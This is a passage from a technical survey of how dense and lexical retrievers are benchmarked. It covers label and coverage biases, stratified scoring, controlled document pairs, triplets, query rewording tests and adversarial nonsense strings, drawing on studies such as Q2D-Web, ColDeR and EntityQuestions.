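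A clicked page counts as relevant. The version with 100 million test documents has 9,374 test queries with one label each. The 10-billion-document version has 40,511 labels for the same queries, an average of 4.3 per query.

Before sampling, Chen and colleagues removed queries that few people had issued and queries with no click on a page in ClueWeb22. The remaining queries represent only popular searches that ended in a click, though Chen and colleagues write that the set reflects the real distribution of a commercial search engine. Searches that nobody else has typed, or for which Bing returned nothing worth clicking, are more likely to need a page with different wording, and the filters remove them.

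Web scale also changes how dense retrievers search. Comparing the query with billions of vectors one by one takes too long, so search engines use approximate methods that skip most of them. Chen and colleagues report that embedding models can score in a different order under approximate search than under exact search, so a result at this scale depends on both the model and its index.

A growing number of searches come from AI agents, language models that decide when to search and what for. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) traces the shift from systems that fetched documents once before answering to systems that use search as a general tool. An agent often can't use the user's own words as the query. If someone who has been discussing a leaking tap asks "and what would that cost?", the agent has to write a query that makes sense by itself, such as "cost of replacing tap washer".

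Agents often write queries like experienced web searchers, putting quotation marks around phrases that must match exactly, which favours retrievers that match words. An agent can also replace a user's vague description with the usual technical term before the retriever sees the query. A benchmark of agent queries may therefore contain fewer low-overlap cases than the users' original questions would, and a good score on it is weak evidence of how the retriever would handle those questions directly.

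### A web-scale benchmark of agent queries

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, hosts Q2D-Web, a benchmark of queries that agents wrote from real users' questions and the conversations around them. It has 70,000 queries in ten languages and 190 million web documents, more than 20 times the number of passages in MS MARCO. According to Bykov (2026), earlier large collections came with few queries, while benchmarks with many queries searched only millions of documents.

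The benchmark has three sets of labels, which differ in what makes a document count as relevant.

| Label set | Where the positive labels come from | What the set can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent citations | Documents that the agent cited | Useful pages that the agent never received or did not cite |
| Production rankings | The results of the deployed search system | Pages that the system ranked too low or did not find |
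| Combined | Both of the above, plus a language model's judgments of other pooled documents | Pages outside the pool, and pages that the model misjudged |

Bykov tested 13 retrievers, including keyword, dense and late-interaction models. Late-interaction models store several vectors per document instead of one and compare each one with the query's vectors. The ranking of the 13 retrievers hardly depended on the label set but differed substantially between subjects, languages and types of query. Perplexity's *Q2D-Web Leaderboard* therefore lets readers choose the label set and break the scores down by categories such as language.

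The best system also varies across smaller datasets. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven standard datasets. The dense retriever NV-Embed-v2 did best on four of them. SPLADE-v3, which learns a weight for each word and can add related words, came first on MS MARCO. GritLM led on datasets whose queries include instructions.

Language can matter a great deal because a query and a document in different languages share little except names and numbers. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) measured this on BrowseComp-Plus with English questions and translated evidence. BM25 found far less evidence than it had in English, while the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B found the most under every condition. Giving the agents the right evidence directly raised accuracy by over 55 percentage points with the original documents and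 by roughly 65 to 75 with the translations.

The agreement between Q2D-Web's label sets is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because clicks, citations and production rankings can only label pages that a deployed system already surfaced. If that system misses a page because of the page's wording, the citations and the rankings both omit it, and part of their agreement about the retrievers comes from this shared gap.

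The combined set is a better check, since its pool can include pages that the production system missed. If the production labels had strongly favoured one kind of retriever, these extra judgments should have changed the order. But the combined set also contains all the labels of the other two, so some agreement is to be expected anyway. Pooling bias also remains for pages that no contributing system returned, and a small group of low-overlap queries could have poor labels without affecting the overall order. Anyone using Q2D-Web to look for lexical shortcuts should compute the overlap coefficient for each query and compare the systems separately on the low-overlap ones.

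### Testing on part of the corpus

If a dense retriever represents each of the 190 million documents as a vector of 768 numbers at four bytes each, the vectors alone take up about 584 gigabytes, and every new model needs its own set. Bykov therefore tested whether a third of the corpus would be enough.

The choice of documents used reciprocal rank fusion, a way of merging several rankings. A document gets points from each ranking r that includes it, and more points for a higher rank:

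$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

With the common setting of k = 60, a document ranked 1st by one retriever and 10th by another gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.031. A document ranked 5th by only one of them gets 1/65, or 0.015. Keeping the third of the corpus selected this way left the models in the same order under the combined labels, while Recall@1000 rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

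Selecting documents at random would have made the test much easier. If two thirds of the other documents were removed at random, a gold document at rank 3,000 in the full corpus would move up to about rank 1,000 and may then count as found. Fusion keeps the documents that retrievers rank high, which are the distractors that outrank the gold document.

Even an increase of 3 to 7 points matters when comparing scores. In an earlier Perplexity test on 30 million pages, described in The Decoder's *Perplexity open sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba*, Perplexity's 4-billion-parameter model found 91.7% of the relevant documents in its top 1,000 results and the competing Qwen3 model found 88.6%. Testing the same model on the full corpus and then on a third of it could produce a gap of that size. The smaller corpus could also make the score too high for a new retriever that did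 not contribute to the selection, because distractors that mislead only that retriever may be missing.

### Topics that the queries leave out

A large number of queries does not guarantee that they cover the whole corpus. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, measured coverage in three of BEIR's smaller datasets: NFCorpus (medicine), FiQA (finance) and SciDocs (scientific papers). They call their method semantic stratification, because it divides the queries into groups, or strata, by meaning. It has four steps:

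1. A language model lists the entities in each document, such as diseases or study methods, with a short description of each.
2. An encoder turns each name and description into a vector.
3. An algorithm links entities that have similar vectors and groups them into clusters, which serve as topics. A document belongs to every cluster that contains one of its entities.
4. The researchers count how many queries reach each cluster.

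The queries covered only 50.9% of the clusters in NFCorpus and 60.9% in FiQA, but 89.2% in SciDocs. In NFCorpus, 26 clusters contained 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. One of them, on immune cells and their functions, had 122 documents and one query. The under-covered clusters also had lower nDCG@10 scores on average. Klearman and colleagues conclude that retrieval tends to be worse in the clusters that benchmarks under-test, so average scores can substantially overestimate quality.

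This is good evidence that the benchmarks leave topics untested, but much weaker evidence that they under-represent hard cases. If each of NFCorpus's 323 queries counts once, 1.1% of them is about four queries, too few to establish how well retrieval works in 26 clusters. When the researchers generated new queries for clusters that had none, they found unexpected strengths as well as failures. The untested topics were mostly about methods, such as statistics and clinical trial design. People may seldom search for these, and if so, a benchmark built to represent users should have few such queries.

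Some of the low scores also come from bad labels rather than hard retrieval. The query "Arkansas" had gold documents about research conducted there, but the documents never mention the state, so no retriever could find them from their text. "Raw Food Diet Myths" scored just as low, with an nDCG@10 of about 0.14, because the query is colloquial and the relevant papers use scientific terms. Queries about endocrine disruptors, which share their vocabulary with the papers, scored 0.76. A low cluster average can come from bad labels or from a difference in wording, so somebody has to read the queries and documents to tell which.

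Topic is a rather poor guide to difficulty. For the dense retriever on NFCorpus, nDCG@10 had a standard deviation of 0.31 over all queries and 0.29 within clusters, so the clusters account for about an eighth of the variance (1 − (0.29/0.31)²). On FiQA the share is about a twentieth.

Klearman and colleagues obtained larger differences by grouping queries by their relation to the gold documents. Suppose the query has m gold documents. Let C_1 to C_m be the sets of clusters that these documents belong to, U all of those clusters together, and C_q the query's own clusters. The dispersion Δ and the alignment J are then:

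$$\Delta=\frac{|U|}{|C_1|+\dots+|C_m|},\qquad J=\frac{|C_q\cap U|}{|C_q\cup U|}$$

For example, a query about tap repair might have two gold documents, one in the clusters "tap repair" and "tools" and the other in "tap repair" and "prices". They have four cluster memberships across three different clusters, so Δ is 3/4. The query is in one of the three clusters, so J is 1/3. The researchers split the queries into three equal groups on each measure. Mean nDCG@10 ranged from 0.25 for queries with high dispersion and low alignment to 0.62 for those with low dispersion and high alignment.

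But a query with a single gold document always has a Δ of 1, the highest possible value, so part of the effect may come from the number of gold documents. J is closer to a measure of word overlap, but it compares topics, so a query about a "dripping tap" and a document about a "leaking faucet" can belong to the same clusters without sharing a word. A test of whether benchmarks lack low-overlap queries would need to group the queries by overlap coefficient.

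### How the mix of queries decides the winner

The weight of each cluster of queries in the average can change which system wins. Klearman and colleagues compared two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, on 1,000 random resamples of the NFCorpus queries. OpenAI's model won in 32.2% of resamples when every query counted equally, and in 63.3% when every cluster counted equally.

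The same thing can happen with word overlap. In an invented example, system A has an average nDCG@10 of 0.72 on high-overlap queries and 0.20 on low-overlap ones, while system B has 0.68 and 0.36. If a share p of the queries has low overlap, A's overall score is 0.72(1 − p) + 0.20p, and B's is 0.68(1 − p) + 0.36p.

| Share of low-overlap queries | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.668 | 0.648 |
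| 20% | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.460 | 0.520 |

A leads by 0.04 on high-overlap queries and B by 0.16 on low-overlap ones, so they tie when p, the share of low-overlap queries, is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 20%. A therefore scores higher on a benchmark with 10% low-overlap queries, and B scores higher on one with 50%. B's lead would be even clearer on BRIGHT, where most questions have answers that use different words. Each result holds only for a service with a similar mix of queries.

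A test can contain one mix and still estimate the score for another. The stratified mean averages the scores within each group k, then weights each group by its share w_k of the searches in actual use. If the group has n_k test queries, chosen at random within it, and a score variance of σ_k², the estimate and its variance are:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{strat}}=\sum_k w_k\hat\mu_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{strat}})=\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

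If group k makes up a share w_k of real searches but ŵ_k of test queries, the unweighted average is off by the sum of (ŵ_k − w_k)μ_k over all groups, where μ_k is the true mean score of group k. For example, if 10% of real searches have low overlap but half of the test queries do, A's unweighted score is 0.460, which is 0.208 below the correct 0.668. Weighting can't correct for a group with no test queries, because there is no score to weight.

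The variance formula shows how to divide a limited number of queries. The table gives standard errors (the square roots of the variances) for A with 1,000 test queries. It assumes that 10% of real searches have low overlap and that the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, similar to the values on NFCorpus.

| Test queries | Error of A's weighted overall score | Error of A's low-overlap score |
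|---|---|---|
| 900 high-overlap, 100 low-overlap | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 500 high-overlap, 500 low-overlap | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The even split makes the low-overlap score more than twice as precise and the overall score only slightly less precise. It is better for detecting a lexical shortcut, provided the tester reports both group scores and weights the overall score. To compare A with B, the tester should apply the same formula to the difference between their scores on each query, because both systems answer the same queries and tend to do badly on the same ones.

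The real share of low-overlap queries is still hard to find. Computing overlap requires gold documents, which a search company would naturally take from its logs of clicks or citations. But if its search engine tends to miss relevant pages with different wording, those pages won't be in the logs, and the estimated share will be too low. A company that estimates 10% would choose system A, but the true share might be 25%, where system B is better. The company can check its estimate by taking a random sample of queries, including some with no clicks, and having people judge results from several different kinds of retriever. The check doesn't need to be very precise, since it only has to show whether the share is above or below 20%.

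## Building document pairs that isolate a shortcut

A retriever may score badly on low-overlap queries for reasons other than their wording. Those queries may also concern harder subjects, or have longer gold documents. To test the wording by itself, a tester can build a controlled pair, which is two documents that differ in one property, and compare the scores that a retriever gives them for the same query. For "fix leaking tap", one such pair would be:

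- "To fix a leaking tap, close the valve and replace the washer"
- "To mend a dripping tap, close the valve and replace the washer"

Both documents give the same instructions in twelve words, but the first contains all three query terms and the second contains only "tap". One pair is weak evidence, because "mend" is also a rarer word than "fix", and that may affect the retriever's scores. Over several hundred pairs, such differences should mostly cancel out, provided they don't all shift the scores in the same direction.

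### From a recorded fact to two documents

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, worked out a recipe for making pairs in bulk. Their dataset, ColDeR, starts from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have recorded facts as a subject, a relation and an object. The recipe has four steps:

1. Take a fact, such as Leonessa (subject), sister city (relation), Gonesse (object), and put the subject into a fixed question for that relation: "What is the sister city of Leonessa?"
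2. Find the evidence sentence, which names both the subject and the object. Here it is "Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse". Use only facts that have a single evidence sentence in the article.
3. Sort the article's other sentences into those that name the subject but not the object, and those that name neither.
4. Assemble two documents from these sentences that differ in the property under test.

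Re-DocRED is a corrected version of an older dataset that had missed many facts. Without the correction, a missed fact could leave the answer in a document that is supposed to lack it.

To decide which properties to vary, Fayyaz and colleagues first examined 60 retrieval failures. A long document contributed to 33 of them, a missing answer to 19, a differently written name to 11, a repeated name to six and the position of the evidence to two (some failures had more than one cause). They then built 250 pairs for each test. The last column of the table lists what else can differ between the two documents in a pair.

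| Property | First document | Second document | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the answer | Evidence sentence, then sentences that name neither | Sentence that names only the subject, then the same other sentences | The rest of the opening sentence |
| Position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end | Nothing |
| Form of the name | The form that the query uses | Another form of the same name | Often the length |
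| Length | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence, then others from the article | The amount of off-topic text |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two that name the subject | Evidence sentence and two that name neither | How much of the text is about the subject |

Six dense retrievers generally gave the first document the higher score. The main exception was Contriever, which was trained without relevance labels and favoured the documents that lacked the answer. Length, position and the form of the name had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one.

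### Why t is not an effect size

Fayyaz and colleagues report these preferences as paired t-statistics. For each query, the tester subtracts the second document's score from the first document's score. The t-statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d̄ is the average difference, σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a t above 1.97 or below −1.97 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

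The t statistic grows with the number of pairs as well as with the retriever's preference, so a small preference can produce a large t. Suppose the average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 250 pairs t is 3.2, and with 1,000 pairs it is 6.3, although the preference is the same. Dividing t by √n gives 0.2 in both cases. This is the average difference in standard deviations, which is an effect size. With 250 pairs, a preference of 0.12 standard deviations is enough for statistical significance. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a retriever with that preference scores the first document higher in only 55% of pairs.

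Even this effect size can be large when the preference is too small to change most rankings. If the differences average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the effect size is 2 and t is 31.6, but a gap of 0.001 would seldom move a document past its competitors. So a tester should also report the share of pairs in which each document scores higher, and compare the average difference with the usual gap between a gold document and the highest-ranked distractor.

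### Properties that change together

Fayyaz and colleagues guarded well against hidden differences in their test of name forms by varying the name in the query as well as in the document. Both retrievers gave the higher score to the document that used the same form of the name as the query. For a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, t was 14.37 with short-form queries and 21.05 with long-form queries, and for DRAGON+ it was 16.62 and 21.04. A general preference for short names or short documents can't explain this, since the preference reversed with the query.

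That is good evidence that these retrievers favor exact matches. Both documents in the pair are relevant, so their order hardly matters to the user. The preference becomes an error only when the document with the other form of the name ranks below an irrelevant one.

The pairs that test for the answer isolate it less well. In the Leonessa example, the second document opens by describing Leonessa as "a town and comune" and giving its location. The swap removes both the answer, Gonesse, and the phrase "is twinned with", which expresses the relation. A retriever that favours the first document may have responded to either.

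Changing only the answer avoids that problem but introduces another. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared passages that differed only in the object of a fact. For each of eight retrievers, they measured how much more strongly the underlying model predicted the well-known object than an alternative. The more strongly it predicted an object, the higher the retriever tended to score the passage containing it, even when that passage stated the wrong relation. A tester who replaces a famous answer with an obscure one may therefore be measuring familiarity. Using each object as the right answer in some pairs and the wrong one in others would balance this out.

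Position is easy to hold constant and should be, because its effect differs between models. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), the researchers moved the evidence to ten places within the same document. Models fine-tuned on documents with the evidence at the start or at the end gave the highest scores to evidence near that same position. Training on evidence spread evenly through the documents made the scores vary much less with position. So if a pair puts the shared words first and the answer last, one model would favour the shared words and another the answer.

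### A foil that combines several shortcuts

Fayyaz and colleagues also built a harder test, in which a document without the answer, called the foil, has several advantages at once. When the question is who published the video game Assassin's Creed Unity, the foil gives the game's name twice and then says that it received mixed reviews. The other document contains the evidence sentence, which names Ubisoft, with the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria before and after it.

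Besides the original six models, this test included ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model, and ReasonIR-8B, a dense retriever trained for queries that need reasoning. A negative t in the table means the foil scored higher on average.

| Retriever | Pairs in which the document with the answer scored higher | t |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% (1 of 250) | −34.58 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% (1) | −41.49 |
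| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.8% (2) | −42.25 |
| DRAGON-RoBERTa | 0.8% (2) | −36.53 |
| DRAGON+ | 1.2% (3) | −40.94 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% (6) | −32.92 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% (19) | −20.96 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% (20) | −36.92 |

DRAGON-RoBERTa and ReasonIR-8B have almost the same t, but ReasonIR-8B chose the right document ten times as often. Ranking the retrievers by t would hide that difference.

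These failures are severe, but they don't isolate the effect of word overlap. The foil repeats the game's name, but it is also much shorter, puts its key sentence nearer the start and contains no unrelated text. Length and position had stronger effects than repetition in the single-property tests, so they may account for most of the result. The document with the answer is rather artificial too, since few real pages contain one sentence about a video game among eight about a Nigerian town.

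To measure the effect of repetition, a tester could put the foil's sentence among the same eight unrelated sentences, in the same place as the evidence sentence, and vary only how often the game's name appears. Varying length and position in the same way, separately and together, would show how much each contributes.

The researchers then gave each foil an extra sentence containing a false answer. Five of the six original retrievers always scored this version above the document with the right answer. GPT-4o models did 34% worse when given this version than when given no document, so this kind of retrieval error can do more harm than retrieving nothing.

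### Triplets with a paraphrase and an overlapping distractor

ColDeR's name test keeps the meaning and changes the words. A triplet adds the opposite case by combining an anchor sentence and its paraphrase with a distractor that repeats many of the anchor's words but means something else. Adding "not" is an extreme way to make a distractor, since one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, count a triplet as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate over a set T of triplets is:

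$$\text{SR}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[\delta(a,p)<\min\{\delta(a,d),\,\delta(p,d)\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. δ is the distance between two vectors after scaling both to length 1, which equals √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.80 for anchor and paraphrase, 0.90 for anchor and distractor, and 0.70 for paraphrase and distractor. The distances are then 0.63, 0.45 and 0.77, so the triplet fails because the distractor is closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is.

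A model with random distances would succeed a third of the time. The criterion is also stricter than search requires. If the anchor is the query, the paraphrase only has to be closer to it than the distractor is, and the distance between the paraphrase and the distractor doesn't matter.

Rizwan and colleagues used 125,000 triplets from 5,000 entries in CounterFact, a dataset of statements about people, places and other entities. They also used 4,752 triplets from SugarCrepe++, a dataset of image captions. The table gives examples and shows how many of the anchor's distinct words each sentence repeats.

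| Source and change | Anchor | Distractor | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, another person | Justin Fleming was originally from | Andrew Durante is originally from (2 of 5) | Justin Fleming was native to (3 of 5) |
| SugarCrepe++, new attribute | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes | The anchor with "closed" in place of "open" (8 of 9) | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes (6 of 9) |
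| SugarCrepe++, new relation | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building (6 of 7) | The building contains the parked motorcycle (3 of 7) |
| SugarCrepe++, objects swapped | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake (8 of 8) | The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon (6 of 8) |

The two embedding models in the study, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the caption's main object changed and poorly when only an attribute or relation changed.

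The CounterFact example suggests why that set is easy. The paraphrase keeps the person's name and the distractor changes it, so a model can succeed just by matching names. The paraphrase also shares more words with the anchor than the distractor does, so counting shared words would work too. Rizwan and colleagues chose the five most similar of the ten distractors available for each entry, but even the most similar one may share fewer words with the anchor than the paraphrase does. Dropping every triplet in which the paraphrase shares more words with the anchor than the distractor does would remove such cases.

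The SugarCrepe++ examples do have more overlap in the distractor. But a distractor that changes one word of a caption also tends to describe a similar scene, and a model may place the two sentences close together for that reason. A second distractor with the same meaning and less overlap would help to separate the explanations. "The parked motorcycle stands outside the building" repeats three of the anchor's seven words, as many as the paraphrase does. If the model succeeds with this distractor and fails with the original one, the wording is the likely cause. If it fails with both, it probably doesn't represent the difference between inside and outside well enough. (Developers can also train a model on triplets like these, but they then need different ones for testing.)

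Idioms provide overlapping distractors without such editing. A page about beans spilled on a kitchen floor shares words with a query about someone who "spilled the beans", while a page about a leaked secret may share none. *IdioLink* (2026) uses 107 idioms in both their literal and figurative senses, with 10,700 documents and 2,140 queries. Embedding models from the BGE, E5, Contriever and Qwen families all performed poorly on it.

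### Rewording only the correct answer

A tester can also start from questions that a model already gets right and reword the answers. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) does this with FACTOR, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy. The query is the beginning of a text, and the four options are possible next sentences, one true and three each with a small factual error. The retriever's choice is the option with the highest cosine similarity to the query.

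Even the best retriever tested, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, picked the right answer over three near-copies on only 33.3% of questions, when guessing would give 25%. Adding 996 options from other questions lowered its accuracy only to 26.6%, so the near-copies cause most of its errors.

GPT-4.1 then reworded the correct option to be as unlike the query as possible while keeping its meaning. Wu and colleagues retested each model only on the questions it had already answered correctly.

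| Model | Correct at first | Still correct after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral (retriever) | 1,343 | 400 (29.8%) |
| FollowIR-7B (reranker) | 1,934 | 856 (44.3%) |

(The text of the paper names another reranker, mxbai-rerank-large-v2, but the chart of results names FollowIR-7B, and the 1,934 correct answers fit FollowIR-7B's accuracy. The summary's statement that over two thirds of the correct predictions became wrong is true only of the retriever.)

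Some of this loss would occur with any rewording, because a model that picks answers at random on many questions gets some right by luck and will probably miss most of those on a second try. If each model reliably answered some questions and picked evenly among the four options on the rest, and rewording affected only the random picks, about 50% of the retriever's correct answers and 73% of the reranker's would stay correct. Both models kept fewer than that, so the rewording probably hurt them beyond the loss expected from chance. But the retest leaves out questions a model first got wrong, some of which it might have got right after the rewording, so it can't measure the change in overall accuracy.

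It's less clear that the loss of shared words caused the harm. GPT-4.1 reworded the correct option but not the three false ones, so only the correct option changed in style and lost the sentence structure of the original text. Either of these changes could also have lowered its score. The new style might instead have raised it, since Dai and colleagues found that neural retrievers tend to favour machine-written text.

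The paper's example shows that an instruction to reduce similarity doesn't guarantee less overlap. The query is about the title "Telegraph Act", and the correct option says that the bill "may have been known as a Telegraph Bill". One false option has "Wireless" in place of "Telegraph". The original correct option shares seven different words with the query, and the false option shares six. The reworded correct option loses "Act" but gains "legislation", which is also in the query, so it still shares seven. Wu and colleagues checked 50 reworded options and found lower overlap, but a tester should compute the overlap for every reworded option.

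A fairer test would repeat every question after GPT-4.1 had reworded all four options with the same instruction. If accuracy fell when only the correct option was reworded but not when all four were, the likely cause would be the contrast in wording between the options.

### Rewording the query

Changing the query is cheaper than building document pairs, because the corpus and the labels stay the same. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight dense retrievers with five kinds of change on four datasets. They measured the relative loss in nDCG@10:

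$$\text{Drop rate}=\frac{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{changed}}}{s_{\text{original}}}\times 100\%$$

The table gives the range across retrievers for four of the changes on MS MARCO.

| Change | Method | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Misspell one keyword of more than three letters | 6–42% |
| Synonym | Replace one word with a neighbour in a word-vector space or a synonym from the dictionary WordNet | 22–27% |
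| Paraphrase | Translate the query into another language and back, or use a paraphrasing model | 13–20% |
| Keywords only | Remove function words such as "the" and "does" | 3–10% |

Typos produced the largest differences between models. They lowered Contriever's score by about 42%, from 0.407 to about 0.24, and lowered the scores of three general-purpose retrievers based on large language models by 6% to 12%. Synonyms hurt all the retrievers by similar amounts, so the newer models were more resistant to typos but not to changes of vocabulary. The fifth change, swapping two words, lowered Contriever's score on Natural Questions by only about 3% and hurt several of the newer models more.

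The synonym results suggest that retrievers rely on exact words, but they may overstate how much, because the method also damages some queries. For example, it turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". The new query is ungrammatical and no longer contains the phrase "come out", so a retriever that understood the original perfectly could still do worse. To estimate how much of the drop comes from damaged queries, people could mark the changed queries that kept their meaning, and the tester could recompute the drop rate on those alone.

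Query length matters too. MS MARCO queries average six words, so replacing one word with a synonym changes about a sixth of the query. In another dataset, HotpotQA, questions average 17.6 words, and paraphrasing lowered retrieval performance by only about 3%. Drop rates from short and long queries are therefore comparable only if the tester also reports how much of the wording changed.

Li and colleagues left BM25 out of these tests. Its drop rate would have been a useful baseline because BM25 only matches words, so it loses all the points for a replaced word unless the synonym happens to occur in the document. A dense retriever with a similar drop rate would be more strongly suspected of relying on shared words.

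In *SURE or Not?*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a broader benchmark from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and FiQA. It divides understanding into semantic precision, abstraction and equivalence. They tested ten retrievers with 110 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the models struggled to recognise the same meaning in different words and to handle fine differences in meaning between texts with different amounts of information.

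Larger models did not necessarily do better on SURE, but Li and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust. These findings are compatible because models from different families differ in training data as well as size. Kong and colleagues found that more diverse training data generally helped on the difficult tasks.

### High scores without shared words

The tests above take a high score for a differently worded document as a sign that the retriever has matched its meaning. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) showed that dense retrievers can also give high scores to meaningless strings that share no words with the query.

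The method starts with 256 characters of filler and changes one character at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the string's cosine similarity to the query. It rejects any string that contains a query word of three or more letters. After 50,000 attempts, Gupta inserted the finished string into the corpus and compared its score with that of the query's best gold document. If s_q is the string made for query q, and G(q) is the set of gold documents for q, the success rate over a set Q of queries is:

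$$\text{Success}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{score}(q,s_q)>\max_{d\in G(q)}\text{score}(q,d)\right]$$

Gupta tested five dense retrievers on seven datasets, with 256 queries from each. The strings scored higher on average than the best gold documents in 32 of the 35 combinations, and in 28 of them the median string ranked first in the whole corpus. Success rates ranged from 19.1% for the retriever BGE-M3 to 99.2% for E5, both on ArguAna, a dataset of arguments and counterarguments.

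The control experiments on SciFact test for lexical shortcuts more directly. The table gives the share of queries for which each kind of string scored higher than the best gold document.

| String | E5 | BGE-base | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised, without query words | 98.4% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Optimised, without any letters | 44.1% | 37.9% | 56.6% |
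| The query's words, repeated | 96.9% | 97.7% | 99.2% |

A string that only repeats the query's words beat the best gold document almost every time, and it needs no optimisation. Real corpora are very unlikely to contain the optimised strings, but they do contain text that repeats the query, such as the very short documents in Touché 2020 whose titles repeat it.

The optimised strings may also rely partly on word matching. The rule against query words applies only to whole words, but neural retrievers often split words into pieces, so fragments of the query's words may still raise the score. The method is much less successful without letters, which fits this explanation, but removing letters also leaves it fewer characters to choose from.

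Controlled pairs should include irrelevant documents with both low and high word overlap. A high score for a paraphrase is evidence of matching by meaning only if the retriever also gives low scores to unrelated text with equally few shared words.

The strings worked less well against other kinds of model. With ColBERTv2, the best gold document had the higher average score on five of the seven datasets. A small reranker ranked the gold document higher in 94.4% of pairs, but Gupta reports no strings optimised against the reranker. Strings made for one dense retriever seldom worked against another (on SciFact, those made for E5 succeeded against BGE-base on 8.6% of queries), so the reranker might do worse against strings made for it.

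## Testing whether retrievers overlook words that matter

Many of the pairs and foils in the previous section catch retrievers that give shared words too much weight. But a retriever can pass a test made up only of such cases by giving shared words too little weight.

If every item in a test pairs a relevant paraphrase with an irrelevant document that repeats the query's words, the test covers only two cells of the first section's two-by-two table. A program could then get every item right by picking whichever document shares fewer words with the query. Real retrievers are less crude, but a developer who used this test to choose among them could end up with one that ignores names, product codes, numbers and the word "not".

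The test lacks items in which one exact word decides relevance. For the query "washer for tap K-310", such an item could pair these documents:

- "The K-310 tap takes a half-inch washer"
- "The K-301 tap takes a three-quarter-inch washer"

Both are about washers for taps, and only the model number shows which one answers the query. Here is how often two crude strategies would pick the right document:

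| Test items | Pick the document with more shared words | Pick the document with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase against a distractor that repeats the query | 0% | 100% |
| Exact word against a near-copy without it | 100% | 0% |
| Equal numbers of both | 50% | 50% |

BM25 is much better suited to codes and names than to "not", because it weights words by rarity. In a corpus of a million documents, a model number that occurs in three of them has an IDF of 12.6. If "not" occurs in 400,000, its IDF is only 0.9. A test should therefore score rare names and negation separately.

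### Rare names in EntityQuestions

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that simple questions about named entities can be hard for dense retrievers, in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They built the EntityQuestions dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They wrote a question template for each of 24 relations. For place of birth, the template was "Where was [E] born?", where [E] is the entity's name. They filled in each template with up to 1,000 facts that also appear in a Wikipedia sentence. They left out relations with few possible answers, such as gender, because too many irrelevant passages would contain the right answer by chance.

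The table shows top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages retrieved contains the answer. DPR is the retriever from the 2020 paper that made dense retrieval popular.

| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
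| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |

DPR often confused similar names. For a question about where the Norwegian composer Arve Furset was born, it returned passages about the legendary figures Gard Agdi and Yrsa and about a sailor known as Arvid Noe. For a question about the creator of the television series Veep, its first two results were about Beep the Meep, an alien from the Doctor Who comics. Preferring the exact form of a name does not help in ColDeR's name-form test, but it would be correct here because the similar names belong to different entities.

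To test whether rarity was the problem, Sciavolino and colleagues grouped entities by the number of Wikipedia links to them. DPR did well on the most common entities and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions.

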